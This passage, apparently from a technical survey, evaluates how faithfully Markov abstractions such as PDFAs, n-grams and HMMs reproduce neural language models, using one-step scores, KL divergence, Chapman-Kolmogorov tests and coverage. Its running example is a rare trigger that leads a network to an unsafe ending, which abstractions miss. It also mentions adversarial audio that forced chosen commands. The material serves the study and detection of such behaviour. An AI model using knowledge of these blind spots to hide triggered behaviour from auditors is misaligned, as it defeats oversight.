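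Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer LSTMs with 20 to 100 hidden dimensions. They trained ten of these networks on tasks from SPiCe, a next-symbol prediction competition with data from artificial generators, natural language, software and biology. They compared the method with n-grams, which predict the next token from the previous n − 1, and with weighted automata built by a spectral method, which factorises a matrix of the network's outputs. The table gives WER, with NDCG₅ in brackets. Lower WER and higher NDCG₅ are better.

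| SPiCe task | Symbols | PDFA | Spectral WFA | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.084 (0.987) | 0.053 (0.996) | 0.096 (0.991) |
| 1 | 20 | 0.093 (0.971) | 0.319 (0.909) | 0.337 (0.897) |
| 2 | 10 | 0.080 (0.972) | 0.263 (0.893) | 0.278 (0.894) |
| 3 | 10 | 0.327 (0.928) | 0.466 (0.843) | 0.460 (0.847) |
| 4 | 33 | 0.301 (0.829) | 0.453 (0.727) | 0.099 (0.968) |
| 6 | 60 | 0.593 (0.644) | 0.705 (0.535) | 0.285 (0.888) |
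| 7 | 20 | 0.626 (0.642) | 0.801 (0.472) | 0.441 (0.812) |
| 9 | 11 | 0.503 (0.721) | 0.303 (0.877) | 0.123 (0.961) |
| 10 | 20 | 0.651 (0.593) | 0.845 (0.400) | 0.348 (0.845) |
| 14 | 27 | 0.442 (0.716) | 0.531 (0.653) | 0.079 (0.977) |

The PDFAs were best on tasks 1 to 3, which are small and synthetic, and the n-grams were best on the last six. This is partly because the algorithm that built the PDFAs was limited to 5,000 rows. The PDFAs for those six tasks had between 4,987 and 5,000 states, so the algorithm had merged almost no rows when it stopped. The n-gram tables came from five million samples and had up to 186,601 entries. Weiss and colleagues also chose the best n and the best size of weighted automaton separately for each score, which slightly favours those two methods.

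On Task 1, with a tolerance of t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted an automaton with a single state and a WER of 0.376. With t = 0.05 and no probability thresholds, it produced an automaton with 152 states and a WER of 0.093. With 20 symbols, many probabilities are small, so a tolerance of 0.1 on each one lets very different distributions match.

N-grams do badly when the next token depends on something arbitrarily far back. Weiss and colleagues built three languages of this kind, one of which cycles through nine states whatever the input. The PDFAs had a WER of 0 on all three, while the best n-grams had 0.129, 0.120 and 0.189. On the third language, the n-gram's NDCG was still 0.991. Swapping the leading tokens lowers NDCG only slightly when their probabilities are similar.

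### How often n-grams match a transformer

An n-gram model is a Markov abstraction whose state is the last n − 1 tokens. Its agreement with a language model therefore indicates how much of the language model's behaviour a short, fixed-length context can reproduce.

Nguyen trained transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and on Wikipedia. He compared their predictions with those of 378 rules based on up to seven previous tokens. Each rule forms a pattern by keeping some of these tokens, dropping others, and treating others as wildcards. Its prediction is the distribution of tokens that followed this pattern in the training data. For every transformer prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. The selected rule and the transformer had the same most likely next token in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

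These figures are too high to serve as fidelity scores, because selecting the rule requires the transformer's output. Nguyen accordingly calls the rules a description and not an explanation. A stand-alone abstraction has to fix its rule in advance. The paper includes one such rule, back-off, which uses the longest recent context of up to seven tokens that occurs in the training data:

| Rule | Score | TinyStories, 160M parameters | Wikipedia, 1.4B parameters |
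|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rule for each token | Top choice agrees | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Closest rule for each token | Average TV | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Back-off | Top choice agrees | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Back-off | Average TV | 0.466 | 0.600 |

(The headline figures are slightly higher than the first row because they use the largest single-token gap to select the rule.)

The distances matter because a large enough set of rules can always match the transformer's top token. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule per token, each giving its token probability 1, would do this. But if the transformer gave two tokens probability 0.5 each, the selected rule would still be at a distance of 0.5 from the transformer's distribution.

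On Wikipedia, extending the back-off context from four tokens to seven left top-choice agreement at 43.9% and raised the average distance slightly, from 0.597 to 0.600. Longer contexts are rarer in the training data, so their counts are less reliable. An abstraction with more states has the same problem.

Agreement also varies widely between contexts. Among seven-token contexts that occur only once in the TinyStories training data, the transformer's prediction was close to the count-based one for some and had almost no overlap with it for others. Nguyen found that n-gram rules fit best where transformers from different training runs gave similar predictions.

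Later studies measure related quantities. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the context explain up to 98% of the word-level variance in models' behaviour. Explained variance is not a hit rate, and similarity to the context can depend on words far outside an n-gram's window. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) finds that a hierarchical n-gram model predicts text better than transformers of matched size at short contexts, but worse than the deeper transformers at longer contexts. Two models can predict text equally well while making different predictions, so this comparison does not measure their agreement.

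The effect of model size is less clear. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) correlates 5-gram scores from Wikipedia with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open language models. The correlation was strong, but it varied with model size and was weaker for models trained on deduplicated data. In Nguyen's experiments, agreement with the closest rule barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Because Nguyen chooses a new rule for every token, his method may hide an effect of size that a fixed 5-gram model reveals. These transformers are all much smaller than current frontier models, which Nguyen expects to go well beyond n-gram rules.

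### Splitting visits by history

An average one-step score does not show whether the errors come from merging histories that should be separate. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017), which applies Markov models to physical simulations, explains that a Markov model cannot resolve what happens inside one of its states, so it assumes that the system settles immediately on entering. For a network, this assumption means that the next step must not depend on how the run reached the cell.

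An analyst can test the Markov assumption by taking all visits to one abstract state, grouping them by the preceding state, and counting the next states in each group. If the assumption holds, the groups' next-state distributions differ only by sampling error. The total variation distance between each group's distribution and the chain's measures the violation.

In the trigger example, the chain leaves M for E with probability 0.995 and for U with probability 0.005:

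| Previous state | Share of visits to M | Network, E | Network, U | TV from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 99% | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| T | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The average distance at M is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.0099. Including the first two steps of each run, where the chain is exact, lowers the average to 0.0033. But the distance after T is 0.495, fifty times the average at M. Weighting each history equally, as balanced accuracy does for labels, would give an average of 0.25.

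The ranking scores are even worse at detecting the error. E is the top choice for both the chain at M and the network after N. After T, the network gives the two endings equal probability, so neither order is wrong. NDCG₂ is therefore exactly 1, and the hit rate is 99.5% under Nguyen's rule for ties.

Small groups make the worst-case distance unreliable. If a state has two equally likely successors and a group contains ten visits, sampling error alone produces an average distance of 0.12. With hundreds of groups, some distances will be much larger by chance. A permutation test corrects for this. The analyst shuffles the histories among the visits to each state, recalculates the largest distance, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. A violation is credible if the largest distance in the original data exceeds nearly all of those from the shuffles.

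The choice of split also matters. If the stretch of M were longer, splitting on the previous state alone would not separate the runs with a trigger from those without. The analyst would have to split by whether T occurred anywhere earlier, which is easy if they already suspect T. But an abstraction with many states has far too many possible histories to try.

### Comparing predictions several steps ahead

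Researchers who simulate molecules have a standard test that looks further ahead. They divide a molecule's possible shapes into states and estimate a matrix T(τ) of transition probabilities over a time interval τ, known as the lag time. *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (2022) describes the Chapman-Kolmogorov test as a check that

T(kτ) ≈ T(τ)ᵏ

The left side is estimated by counting where the system is k intervals later. The right side is the chain's prediction, found by multiplying the one-interval matrix by itself. For a language model, the interval τ could be one token or one turn of a conversation.

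In the trigger example, the chain predicts U two steps after T with probability 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. The observed frequency is 0.5, so the chain clearly fails the test. It would also fail if M lasted longer, provided k was large enough to reach the ending, because the chain's probability of U after T would never exceed 0.005. The test can therefore detect some long-range effects that splitting on the previous state misses.

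But the result depends on which matrix entries the analyst compares. The chain gets the overall probability of U right, so it would perfectly pass a test that only followed runs from the start. *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics* (2014) describes a version common in molecular work, which compares the probability of still being in a state after n intervals. The chain would pass that perfectly too, because in the trigger example every run leaves S, N, T and M immediately and stays in E or U permanently, in both the network and the chain. The analyst has to compare whole rows, including the row for T.

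That row must also contain enough data. *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) calls the staying-probability version a particularly hard test because it requires thorough sampling of transitions into and out of the states. Here, 100 visits to T are easily enough, since the standard error of the observed 0.5 is then 0.05. If T never occurs in the data, there is no row to compare.

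*Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2020) notes that a violation of the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation is enough to rule out Markov behaviour. A process that satisfies the equation is not necessarily Markov.

Researchers who model molecules often respond to a failure by lengthening τ, which gives the molecule time to settle within its state. In a language model, a longer τ may not remove the influence of a trigger phrase, because a transformer can attend to the phrase for as long as it stays in the context window. When the influence persists, only splitting the state fixes the failure completely.

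### Histories with the same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a model can have near-perfect one-step scores and badly wrong states. The paper scores a neural network against a known automaton that defines the task, such as a street map. Its results apply here only by analogy, because work on abstractions usually does the reverse and scores an automaton against the network.

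"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is choosing a full column. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two very different positions can allow the same next move and differ only in the longer continuations they allow.

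Vafa and colleagues therefore use two metrics that evaluate continuations of many steps. The compression metric tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. They sample 30 continuations after the first history, using only tokens with probability above 0.01, and check that each token's probability also exceeds 0.01 after the second. A pair scores zero if any token fails this check.

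The distinction metric compares two histories that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model allows after the first history but not after the second. Among the continuations that the model allows only after the first history, precision is the share that are legal only from the first state.

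Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The three sets of routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with noise to imitate traffic, and random walks.

| Training routes | Top choice is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
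| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model's compression precision was also 100% with one-step continuations, but it fell to 50% with full continuations.

The compression metric is strict, since a token with probability 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test with adversarial sequences that does not need them. But the failures in Manhattan had practical consequences when Vafa and colleagues forced detours. Each direction had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. For the model trained on shortest paths, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model, which had scored much better on the distinction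 metric, still completed all its journeys.

For a Markov abstraction, distinction failures are more dangerous than compression failures. The fitted chain in the trigger example has a distinction failure: the continuation "M, then U" is possible in the network after T but not after N, yet the chain gives it a probability of 0.005 after both. The chain's distinction recall for this pair is therefore zero, whether the threshold is above or below 0.005. In a compression failure, the abstraction separates histories that the network treats alike. The extra states leave less data for estimating each state, but they don't necessarily make the predictions wrong.

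The same idea suggests a stronger version of the history-split test. The analyst picks two prefixes that the abstraction maps to the same state, samples continuations from the network after one prefix, and compares the probabilities the network assigns them after each prefix. Large differences mean that the state merges histories with different futures. Since the network accepts any prefix, the analyst can test a rare history without first finding it in the data, but still has to choose which prefixes to compare.

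## Comparing the likelihood of whole traces

One-step scores start each comparison from the network's current position, but most safety questions concern a whole run. A Markov chain gives a probability to every whole trace, so an analyst can check whether these probabilities match the network's.

### From transition probabilities to perplexity

The chain's probability for a trace is the product of its transition probabilities:

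Q(s₀, s₁, s₂, …) = q(s₁ | s₀) × q(s₂ | s₁) × …

In the trigger example, the chain gives S, T, M, U a probability of 0.01 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.00005.

These products become tiny for long traces, so analysts work with logarithms. The log-likelihood per step is the sum of ln Q over a set of traces from the network, divided by the total number of steps. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this number. A model that assigned equal probability to k options at every step would have a perplexity of k.

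Averaged over the network's runs, the fitted chain's log-likelihood is −0.08748 per trace, or −0.0292 per step, for a perplexity of 1.030. These numbers mean little by themselves because the network is random too. Its own probabilities give an average of −0.06293 per trace and a perplexity of 1.021, and no other model can do better on its traces. The shortfall is the KL divergence from the network P to the chain Q:

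KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all traces x

Here the difference is 0.08748 − 0.06293, or about 0.0245 nats per trace. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) uses the same subtraction with the roles reversed. It trains language models on strings from random automata with 16 to 32 states, then subtracts the automaton's exact entropy from the language model's average loss.

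### How one-step errors add up

The KL divergence over traces is the sum of the expected one-step divergences. To prove this chain rule, write P(x) as a product too, with each of the network's probabilities conditioned on the whole history h so far. The logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is then a sum with one term per step, ln [p(next | h) / q(next | current state)]. Hold h fixed and average a term over the next state, and the result is the KL divergence between the two next-state distributions. Averaging over histories and adding up the steps gives

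KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ KL(p(· | hₜ) ‖ q(· | current state)) ]

where the expectation is over histories that the network produces.

The chain in the trigger example is exact for the first two steps, so all of its divergence arises at M. The one-step divergence there is 0.0050 after N and 1.9585 after T, and the weighted sum 0.99 × 0.0050 + 0.01 × 1.9585 is again 0.0245. About 80% of the divergence comes from the 1% of runs that contain the trigger. For a chain fitted by counting on plentiful data, the total is the information that the earlier history carries about the next state once the current state is known, so it measures how badly the abstraction violates the Markov assumption.

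Grouping the terms by state can show where an abstraction fails. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* for language models trained on strings from a known PFA, one branch of which required tracking whether a symbol had occurred an odd number of times. As training examples of that branch increased, the transformer's divergence in the odd state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. They also found that a state's natural frequency is a misleading guide to how hard it is to learn, because automata that rarely visit a state tend to differ in other ways. When they fixed the number of visits by design, the trend in one set of experiments reversed.

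Total variation obeys a similar rule. If the one-step distance is at most e after every history, then the distance between the trace distributions over T steps is at most Te, where T is a number, not the trigger state. To see why, imagine running the network and the chain side by side. As long as their traces are identical, we can draw the two next states jointly so that they differ with probability at most e. The traces therefore separate within T steps with probability at most Te. The two models' probabilities for any event can differ only through runs in which the traces separate, so they differ by at most Te.

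With e = 0.001 and T = 500, the bound is 0.5. The argument also gives a tighter bound, 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, which is about 0.39 here, and some models reach it. For example, if a network always repeats one state and the abstraction leaves that state with probability 0.001 at each step, the distance after 500 steps equals the tighter bound.

Errors can also largely cancel. If the network flips a fair coin 500 times and the abstraction's coin lands heads with probability 0.501, the one-step distance is again 0.001. But the KL divergence is only about 0.000002 per flip, or 0.001 in total. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), so the distance over all 500 flips is below 0.023. An analyst who has both one-step scores can compute both bounds and use the smaller one.

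In the trigger example, the worst-case one-step distance e is 0.495, so the bound Te over three steps is 1.485, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1. Summing the average distance at each step also gives a valid bound, here 0.0099. This equals the true distance between the trace distributions, since the chain is inaccurate only at the last step.

### Direction, zero counts and smoothing

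KL divergence is not symmetric. In the trigger example, KL from the chain to the network is infinite, because the chain gives S, N, M, U a probability of 0.00495 and the network never produces it. In the other direction, that trace adds only about 0.005 nats, because it takes just 0.5% of the chain's probability away from real traces.

KL from network to abstraction instead becomes infinite when the abstraction gives zero probability to a trace the network can produce. This direction is usually the better default for safety work, because omitting a real failure is more dangerous than including a spurious one. It is also easier to estimate, because the traces come from the network. The reverse direction is still useful for an analyst who plans to act on the abstraction's list of failure paths, because it penalises spurious paths such as S, N, M, U.

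Because plain counting gives unseen transitions probability zero, a single held-out trace that contains one makes the average log-likelihood minus infinity. Additive smoothing, which includes the add-one rule as a special case, prevents this by adding a constant α to every count:

q(j | i) = (cᵢⱼ + α) / (cᵢ + αk)

where k is the number of states.

The score of rare transitions then depends on α. For a state with 10,000 visits and six possible successors, an unseen transition lowers the log-likelihood by 9.2 nats with α = 1 and by 13.8 nats with α = 0.01. Smoothing can also create failures. In the trigger example, T has 100 real visits, so with α = 1 the smoothed chain jumps directly from T to U with probability 1/106, or 0.0094. The network never makes this jump, but the smoothed chain gives it nearly twice the probability of U at M. It is sensible to allow only structurally possible transitions,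 choose α on separate data, and report how many held-out traces had probability zero before smoothing.

More selective methods use data from similar contexts. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), small transformers learned to predict sequences from second-order Markov chains with five symbols. Their predictions had lower KL divergence from the true transition probabilities than estimates from additive smoothing did. The transformers gave some weight to contexts that matched only partly, as interpolated n-gram models do to handle sparse counts.

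### Estimating the divergence from samples

A language model can produce too many texts to sum over, so the standard estimate draws texts from the network and averages ln [P(x)/Q(x)]. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but varies a lot between samples, and that it can be negative although the true divergence cannot. In the trigger example, a sample of 99 runs through N and one run S, T, M, E would give an estimate of −0.0019.

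Amini, Vieira and Cotterell reduce the variance by using the sampled texts only as histories. At each position, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, then sum these divergences using the chain rule. They prove that the variance is never higher than the standard estimate's. The network computes its next-token probabilities anyway, so the method needs no extra network computation. For 1,000 runs of the trigger example, it would reduce the standard error from 0.0104 to 0.0061. However, both estimates miss the effect of histories that were not sampled. If none of the runs contains T, both estimates are 0.005, a fifth of the true value.

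Another popular estimate adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each term, which guarantees that no term is negative. Amini and colleagues note that it requires the abstraction to give zero probability wherever the network does. The fitted chain violates this condition because it gives the trace S, N, M, U a positive probability, while the network gives it zero. The estimate would therefore average 0.0196 instead of 0.0245, however many runs the analyst drew.

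Sampling also works for total variation, which equals the average over network traces of 1 − Q(x)/P(x), with negative values set to zero. But all of these estimates require P(x), which for abstract traces can't be read directly from the network because many different texts lead to the same abstract trace, and P(x) is the sum of their probabilities.

### Why different partitions need a common alphabet

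Merging states inflates the likelihood of abstract traces just as it inflates next-state agreement. A chain with a single state gives every trace of a given length probability 1, so its perplexity is 1. Its KL divergence from the network's abstract traces is zero because those traces also consist of that one state. The chain gets these scores although it contains no information about the network.

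We can again fix this by scoring something that all the abstractions must predict, such as the tokens or a fixed set of labelled events. Each state then needs probabilities for the symbols it emits, which turns the chain into a hidden Markov model (HMM). The probability of a text is the sum of its joint probabilities with all the state sequences that could have produced it.

For the trigger example, suppose the observable events are an ordinary phrase or a trigger phrase, then filler text, then a safe or an unsafe ending. The table gives average log-likelihoods per trace for five abstractions, each fitted to the same 10,000 runs, with the number of steps known to be three:

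| Abstraction | Scored on its own states | Scored on the events |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 0 | −3.383 |
| E and U merged | −0.056 | −0.087 |
| Fitted chain | −0.087 | −0.087 |
| M split by history | −0.063 | −0.063 |
| N split in two at random | −0.774 | −0.087 |

The one-state chain ranks first and the exact model third when each model is scored on its own states. Splitting N at random makes the score much worse, even though the predicted behaviour stays the same, because the chain must also predict the random choice between the copies of N. If the models are scored on the events instead, the exact model ranks first and the random split doesn't affect the score.

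The score still depends on the choice of events. If the ending carried no safety label, the fitted chain and the exact model would score the same. Scoring tokens instead avoids this choice, but most tokens in a text have nothing to do with safety, so a token score mainly reflects how well the abstraction predicts ordinary language.

### Bounding the error on every string

Average scores leave open how wrong an abstraction may be on a particular string. Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees*, try to keep the error on each string's probability below a threshold μ:

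|P(x) − Q(x)| ≤ μ for every string x

Their algorithm queries the network and stores the probabilities in a tree with one node per prefix. It merges two nodes only if every stored string affected by the merge keeps a probability within μ of the network's. It then looks for a string that violates the bound. If it finds one, it undoes the merges, adds the string to the tree and starts merging again.

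They prove that this procedure stops with every string inside the bound if the target is a PDFA with finitely many states and its answers contain no noise. A trained recurrent network may not satisfy the first condition. The proof also assumes a perfect search for violations, but their implementation tries a limited number of random strings.

They tested the method on recurrent networks trained on three sets of logs: network traffic (CTU-13), a distributed file system (HDFS) and a supercomputer (BGL). The table gives the largest error on up to 20,000 test sequences, with the automaton's number of states in brackets:

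| Threshold μ | CTU-13 | HDFS | BGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ (14) | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ (1) | 3.0 × 10⁻³ (16) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ (121) | same automaton | 3.0 × 10⁻³ (165) |
| 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ (1,493) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ (14) | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ (918) |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ (3,644) | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ (798) | 3.0 × 10⁻³ (3,500) |

The largest error exceeds the threshold in nine of the 11 reported cases. On BGL, the algorithm reached its limit of 3,500 states at the strictest threshold, and the result was worse than with 918 states. Baumgartner and Verwer traced this to one wrong merge, which made the automaton underestimate the probability of a run of ten identical log events by several orders of magnitude. This run was common in the test data, but the random search had no realistic chance of finding the error. BGL has 321 event types, so ten random draws would produce the run about once in 10²⁵ tries.

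Even when the bound holds, it does not usefully constrain the automaton on strings with probability below μ, because assigning them probability zero satisfies it. At most 1/μ strings can have probability μ or more, so with μ = 10⁻⁵ the automaton has to assign nonzero probability to at most 100,000 strings. Nearly all long texts fall below any practical threshold. For example, a text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

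For example, a one-state automaton, which ignores the order of events, satisfied the bound on the HDFS test data at both 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. Baumgartner and Verwer then used the models to detect anomalies, scoring each sequence by its least probable event. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random anomalous sequence scores higher than a random normal one. The network achieved 0.99, the 14-state automaton 0.92, and the one-state automaton 0.4, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

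The fitted chain in the trigger example would also pass at μ = 0.005, because its error is 0.00495 on each of the four traces. Yet it understates the probability of S, T, M, U by a factor of 100. A bound on the ratio P(x)/Q(x) would expose this, but would be much harder to satisfy.

### Why exact distances are out of reach

Sampling would be unnecessary if we could compute the distance between an automaton and a network exactly. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can do this for all recurrent language models with one hidden layer, ReLU activations and unlimited numerical precision.

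The proof uses an automaton with one state and one symbol, which stops with probability one half at each step. For any computer program, one can build a network that simulates the program in its hidden state and matches the automaton's probabilities until the program halts. The two models are therefore equivalent exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general. Since a distance is zero only for equivalent models, no algorithm can compute a distance either. Limiting the comparison to strings up to a given length makes the problem solvable, but the time required can grow exponentially.

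For networks whose string probabilities are guaranteed to sum to 1, an algorithm can decide whether the two models differ by more than c on any single string. It lists strings until the list holds at least 1 − c of the probability under each model. Only the listed strings need checking, because no other string can have a probability above c under either model. However, the list may be long. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the question is NP-hard for strings up to a given length, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They argue that this extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision.

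These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. Exact methods also exist for simpler pairs of models. Amini and colleagues point out that KL divergence is efficient to compute between two deterministic finite-state models but hard between two nondeterministic ones. One can therefore compare two extracted PDFAs with each other exactly, and compare each with the network by sampling.

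### Distilling language models into hidden Markov models

The largest Markov models of language models come from research on controlled generation, which aims to make a model's text satisfy a condition such as containing given keywords. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) presents GeLaTo, which fits an HMM to texts sampled from GPT2-large by maximising their likelihood. This minimises the KL divergence from the language model to the HMM, because the average negative log-likelihood is that divergence plus an entropy that doesn't depend on the fitted model (see also *Unraveling Syntax*, 2025). The HMM had 4,096 hidden states and was trained for 40 rounds, each using 200,000 new samples of 32 tokens.

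These models are scored on tokens and run without the network, so their likelihoods can be compared even when they have different numbers of states. They can still be large. *Norm-Q* (2025), which compresses such models, reports that an HMM with 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary has 223 million parameters. GPT2-large has 774 million. An HMM of that size is too large to read as a diagram, but a program can still compute with it.

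Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) extend the approach with Ctrl-G, a system described in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. They fitted an HMM with 32,768 states and about two billion parameters to five million samples from TULU2-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Ctrl-G can compute the probability of any event that a deterministic automaton can recognise, such as the phrase "gets cold" appearing somewhere in the text. It pairs each hidden state with each automaton state and works backwards from the last token, computing for every pair the probability that the automaton will accept the finished text. The same calculation would give the probability of a banned phrase appearing. The result is exact for the HMM, but it holds for the language model only as far as the two models agree.

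Both systems satisfied their keyword conditions in 100% of test cases, which is no evidence of fidelity. The systems rule out any token that would make the condition impossible to meet, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the HMM matches the language model. Better evidence comes from GeLaTo's tests of HMMs saved at different stages of training. The quality of the generated sentences, measured by their overlap with human-written ones, rose with the HMM's log-likelihood.

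Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, fitted a standard HMM to GPT2-large and found that its predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one" were almost identical, although "season" is a much more natural continuation for a coach. Part of the reason is that an HMM retains information about the text so far only in its current state. They prove that the information shared between past and future is at most the logarithm of the number of states. This limit is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 3.3 bits for the ten clusters of a small abstraction.

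This limit implies a lower bound on the KL divergence over continuations for any abstraction map that assigns each history to one state. If the network's past and future share I nats of information, the divergence is at least I minus the logarithm of the number of states, however much data is available.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues improved the predictions by using the language model's hidden state to set the probabilities of the HMM's states at each point. Perplexity fell by about 10–15% over whole continuations and by 60% for the next token. This score is network-fed, so part of the improvement comes from the language model rather than the HMM. Adding states was less effective. An HMM with 16,384 states and sparse matrices was not clearly better than an ordinary 1,024-state HMM that needed similar computation.

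A better likelihood also does not guarantee a better result on a particular task. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) steers a language model by using an HMM to estimate whether a continuation will have a property such as toxicity. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues applied this approach to GPT2-large, the standard HMM reduced average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.016. Their improved model had much lower next-token perplexity but reduced toxicity only slightly further, to 0.015. A rough estimate of how the text will continue is evidently enough to steer away from toxicity, but estimating the probability of a rare failure requires a precise one.

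The prompts used for sampling also matter. Ctrl-G's samples come from a general prompt to continue a text. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) instead samples 1,000 continuations, each 500 tokens long, for each of 2,000 prefixes from a set of mathematics problems, and deliberately lets the HMM overfit to them. This improved control on those problems, the only place where the method uses the HMM. The likelihood of such a model on its own training problems would be weak evidence of how well it matches the language model on other kinds of text.

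## Measuring state and transition coverage on held-out inputs

A Markov abstraction has data only for the states and transitions that occurred in the inputs used to build it. If a new input leads the network to a different state or transition, the abstraction gives that step a probability of zero or a value set by the smoothing rule. Coverage measures how rarely this happens. It requires no labels and no probabilities from the network, so it takes less computation than most other scores, but it is also one of the easiest to inflate.

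### Counting what is new

The analyst builds the abstraction on one set of inputs and then freezes the abstraction map. They run the network on a second set, convert each run to an abstract trace, and list the states and transitions that did not occur in the first set's traces. With enough data, they can also list new paths of three or four states. The map has to stay frozen because refitting the clusters or the grid on the combined data would build the new vectors into the abstraction, so they would no longer count as new.

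The coverage percentage depends on which total is the denominator. Suppose the first set visits 100 states, and the held-out runs visit 65, of which five are new. The abstraction already contains 60 of the 65 held-out states, or 92%. This figure is the relevant one for fidelity because it measures how much of the network's behaviour on new inputs the abstraction can describe. Software testers usually divide by the 100 states instead, and would report 60% as a measure of how thoroughly the held-out inputs exercise the model. Adding more held-out runs cannot lower the testers' figure, but it often lowers the fidelity figure because the extra runs keep finding new states.

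*LUNA* (Song et al.) defines coverage as the number of unseen states divided by the number of states in the abstraction, so lower is better. Coverage here is 5%.

All three figures count distinct states, so a state visited once counts as much as one visited a thousand times. Weighting states by frequency instead measures the share of steps covered. If the five new states account for eight of 10,000 held-out steps, the abstraction covers 99.92% of steps. Neither approach measures how many runs stay entirely within the abstraction. If each run is 50 steps long and the eight steps fall in different runs, eight of the 200 runs (4%) leave it.

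### The criteria in DeepStellar

Du, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *DeepStellar*, define five coverage criteria for testing recurrent networks. They build on *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), which used a similar abstraction to test a speech recogniser. Both compress the hidden states with principal component analysis and divide the result into a grid. If S_M is the set of cells that the training data visits and S_T the set that the test data visits, then

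basic state coverage = |S_T ∩ S_M| / |S_M|

Testers use this version of coverage. Weighted state coverage adds up the cells' weights instead of counting the cells. By default, a cell's weight is its share of the training vectors. Basic transition coverage counts transitions, and weighted transition coverage adds up their weights.

The fifth criterion, n-step boundary coverage, uses the cells that the training data never visited but that lie within n grid steps of a visited cell, with steps added up over all directions. The coverage is the share of these cells that the test data reaches. These unvisited cells can be gaps inside the visited region as well as cells around its edge.

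Du and colleagues built abstractions of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, from 193,284 audio clips. They then measured the coverage of 100 ordinary test clips:

| Grid | States in training data | States, basic | States, weighted | Transitions, basic | Transitions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | 595 | 67.9% | 99.7% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | 65,550 | 13.7% | 81.1% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
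| 6 directions, 20 intervals | 1,373,236 | 1.7% | 22.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

On the coarsest grid, the clips miss three-quarters of the distinct transitions but cover 95.5% by weight, because most of the missing ones are rare. On the finest grid, the same clips cover only 5.1% by weight. A coverage figure therefore means little without the grid used to measure it.

It is unclear how the experiments weighted transitions. The paper defines the default weight as the transition probability, so the weights of the transitions out of each state would sum to 1. States that the test data never enters would then add nothing to the covered weight, and weighted transition coverage on the coarsest grid could hardly exceed the state coverage of 67.9%. The reported 95.5% suggests that the experiments weighted each transition by its overall frequency instead.

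Boundary coverage was close to zero throughout. Three-step boundary coverage did not exceed 0.2% on any of these grids, even after Du and colleagues added 1,100 adversarial clips, which they had altered to make the recogniser output a chosen command. The main reason is the large denominator, since a single cell has 62 others within three steps in a three-dimensional grid and 376 in a six-dimensional one. The raw number of visits to cells that were not visited in training is more useful for judging fidelity, because the chain has no outgoing probabilities for those cells.

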